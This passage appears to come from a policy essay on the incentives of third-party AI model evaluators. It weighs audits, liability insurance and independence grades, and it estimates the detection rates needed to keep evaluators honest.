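Assigned evaluators would also need a legal right of access. Otherwise a developer could accept the state's chosen evaluator but give it only limited access to the model. Compulsory audits may also become a formality. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only because the law requires it. The centre's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

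### Mandatory insurance

AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a model's danger loses money when the model causes harm, so it has little reason to hire a lenient evaluator, at least for risks its policy covers. Insurers could also compare evaluators across many clients and stop using poor ones.

Insurance policies cap payouts, however, and an insurer cares only about harm it would pay for. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $300,000 evaluation would help the developer halve that chance. The evaluation would spare the public $50 million of harm on average. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion would save $500,000 on average, so it would buy the evaluation. If the policy paid at most $500 million, the insurer would save only $250,000 and wouldn't buy it.

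Insurers also need evaluations to set premiums. Freedman and Hadfield say that AI insurance is difficult today because insurers have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risk. The first insurers would have to rely on the same few evaluators as everyone else. Insurance looks most promising for moderate, fairly common harms, such as the cost of cleaning up after a model breaks into a company's network. Insurers would soon learn from claims for these harms whose evaluations were reliable.

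### Grades of independence

Without waiting for a law, evaluators could also publish a grade for how independent each evaluation was, along with who chose the evaluator, who paid, what access it had and who controlled publication. A small evaluator that depends on free credits could stay in business as long as it disclosed them. Developers would have a reason to offer better terms if customers or insurers cared about the grade.

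Separate grades for funding, selection, access and publication would describe these arrangements better than a single grade, which would hide too much. METR, for example, takes no fees from AI companies but used $400,000 of OpenAI's credits. OpenAI's embedded assessors see internal files that most evaluators don't, yet some of them need the company's involvement before they can talk to its staff. AI Assurance Levels, an existing proposal, instead grade how strong the assurance is, from a short audit of one system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception.

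Grades also don't measure the quality of the work. An evaluator chosen and paid by the developer may still do careful work, and one with excellent terms can skip reading its transcripts. If overseers never re-check anything, a good grade might make careless testing more profitable, because readers would trust the report more.

### Which terms can be estimated today

The money an evaluator saves by careless work is the easiest term to estimate. Evaluators know what they pay their staff, model prices are public, and an overseer could time each step to see what skipping it would save. The reward for a favourable report is much harder to estimate, because contracts are confidential and much of the reward is future access. If developers published every evaluation they commissioned, researchers could begin to estimate it by checking whether evaluators who write critical reports get fewer invitations.

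American nonprofit evaluators publish their finances, which show roughly the largest fine or bond they could pay. But nobody knows how donors, clients or future employers would react to proven misconduct, and no AI evaluator has yet lost a licence under the new laws.

Overseers could easily publish the chance that an evaluation will be re-checked, because they know how often they re-check. That chance is close to zero for evaluations that are done purely under contract and have no outside overseer. Under AB 1405, it will depend on complaints, which cannot be filed until the registry opens.

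Nobody knows how often a re-check would expose a cheat or falsely accuse an honest evaluator. When an overseer repeats a test, run-to-run differences in scores give a rough idea of how often false accusations would occur, but they don't help when a panel judges the quality of elicitation. An overseer could estimate both rates by asking its reviewers to examine 50 files with planted faults and 50 honest ones. If they caught 40 of the faulty files, the true exposure rate would probably lie between 67% and 89%. Even if they flagged none of the honest files, the true rate of false accusations could be as high as about 6%.

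Under the known terms, an evaluator that saves $180,000 through careless work and can lose at most $800,000 if caught will find honesty more profitable only if the probability of detection is above 22.5%, even with no reward for a favourable report and no false penalties. An overseer that re-checks fewer than 22.5% of evaluations and receives no complaints from insiders or outsiders cannot reach that probability, however good its reviewers are.
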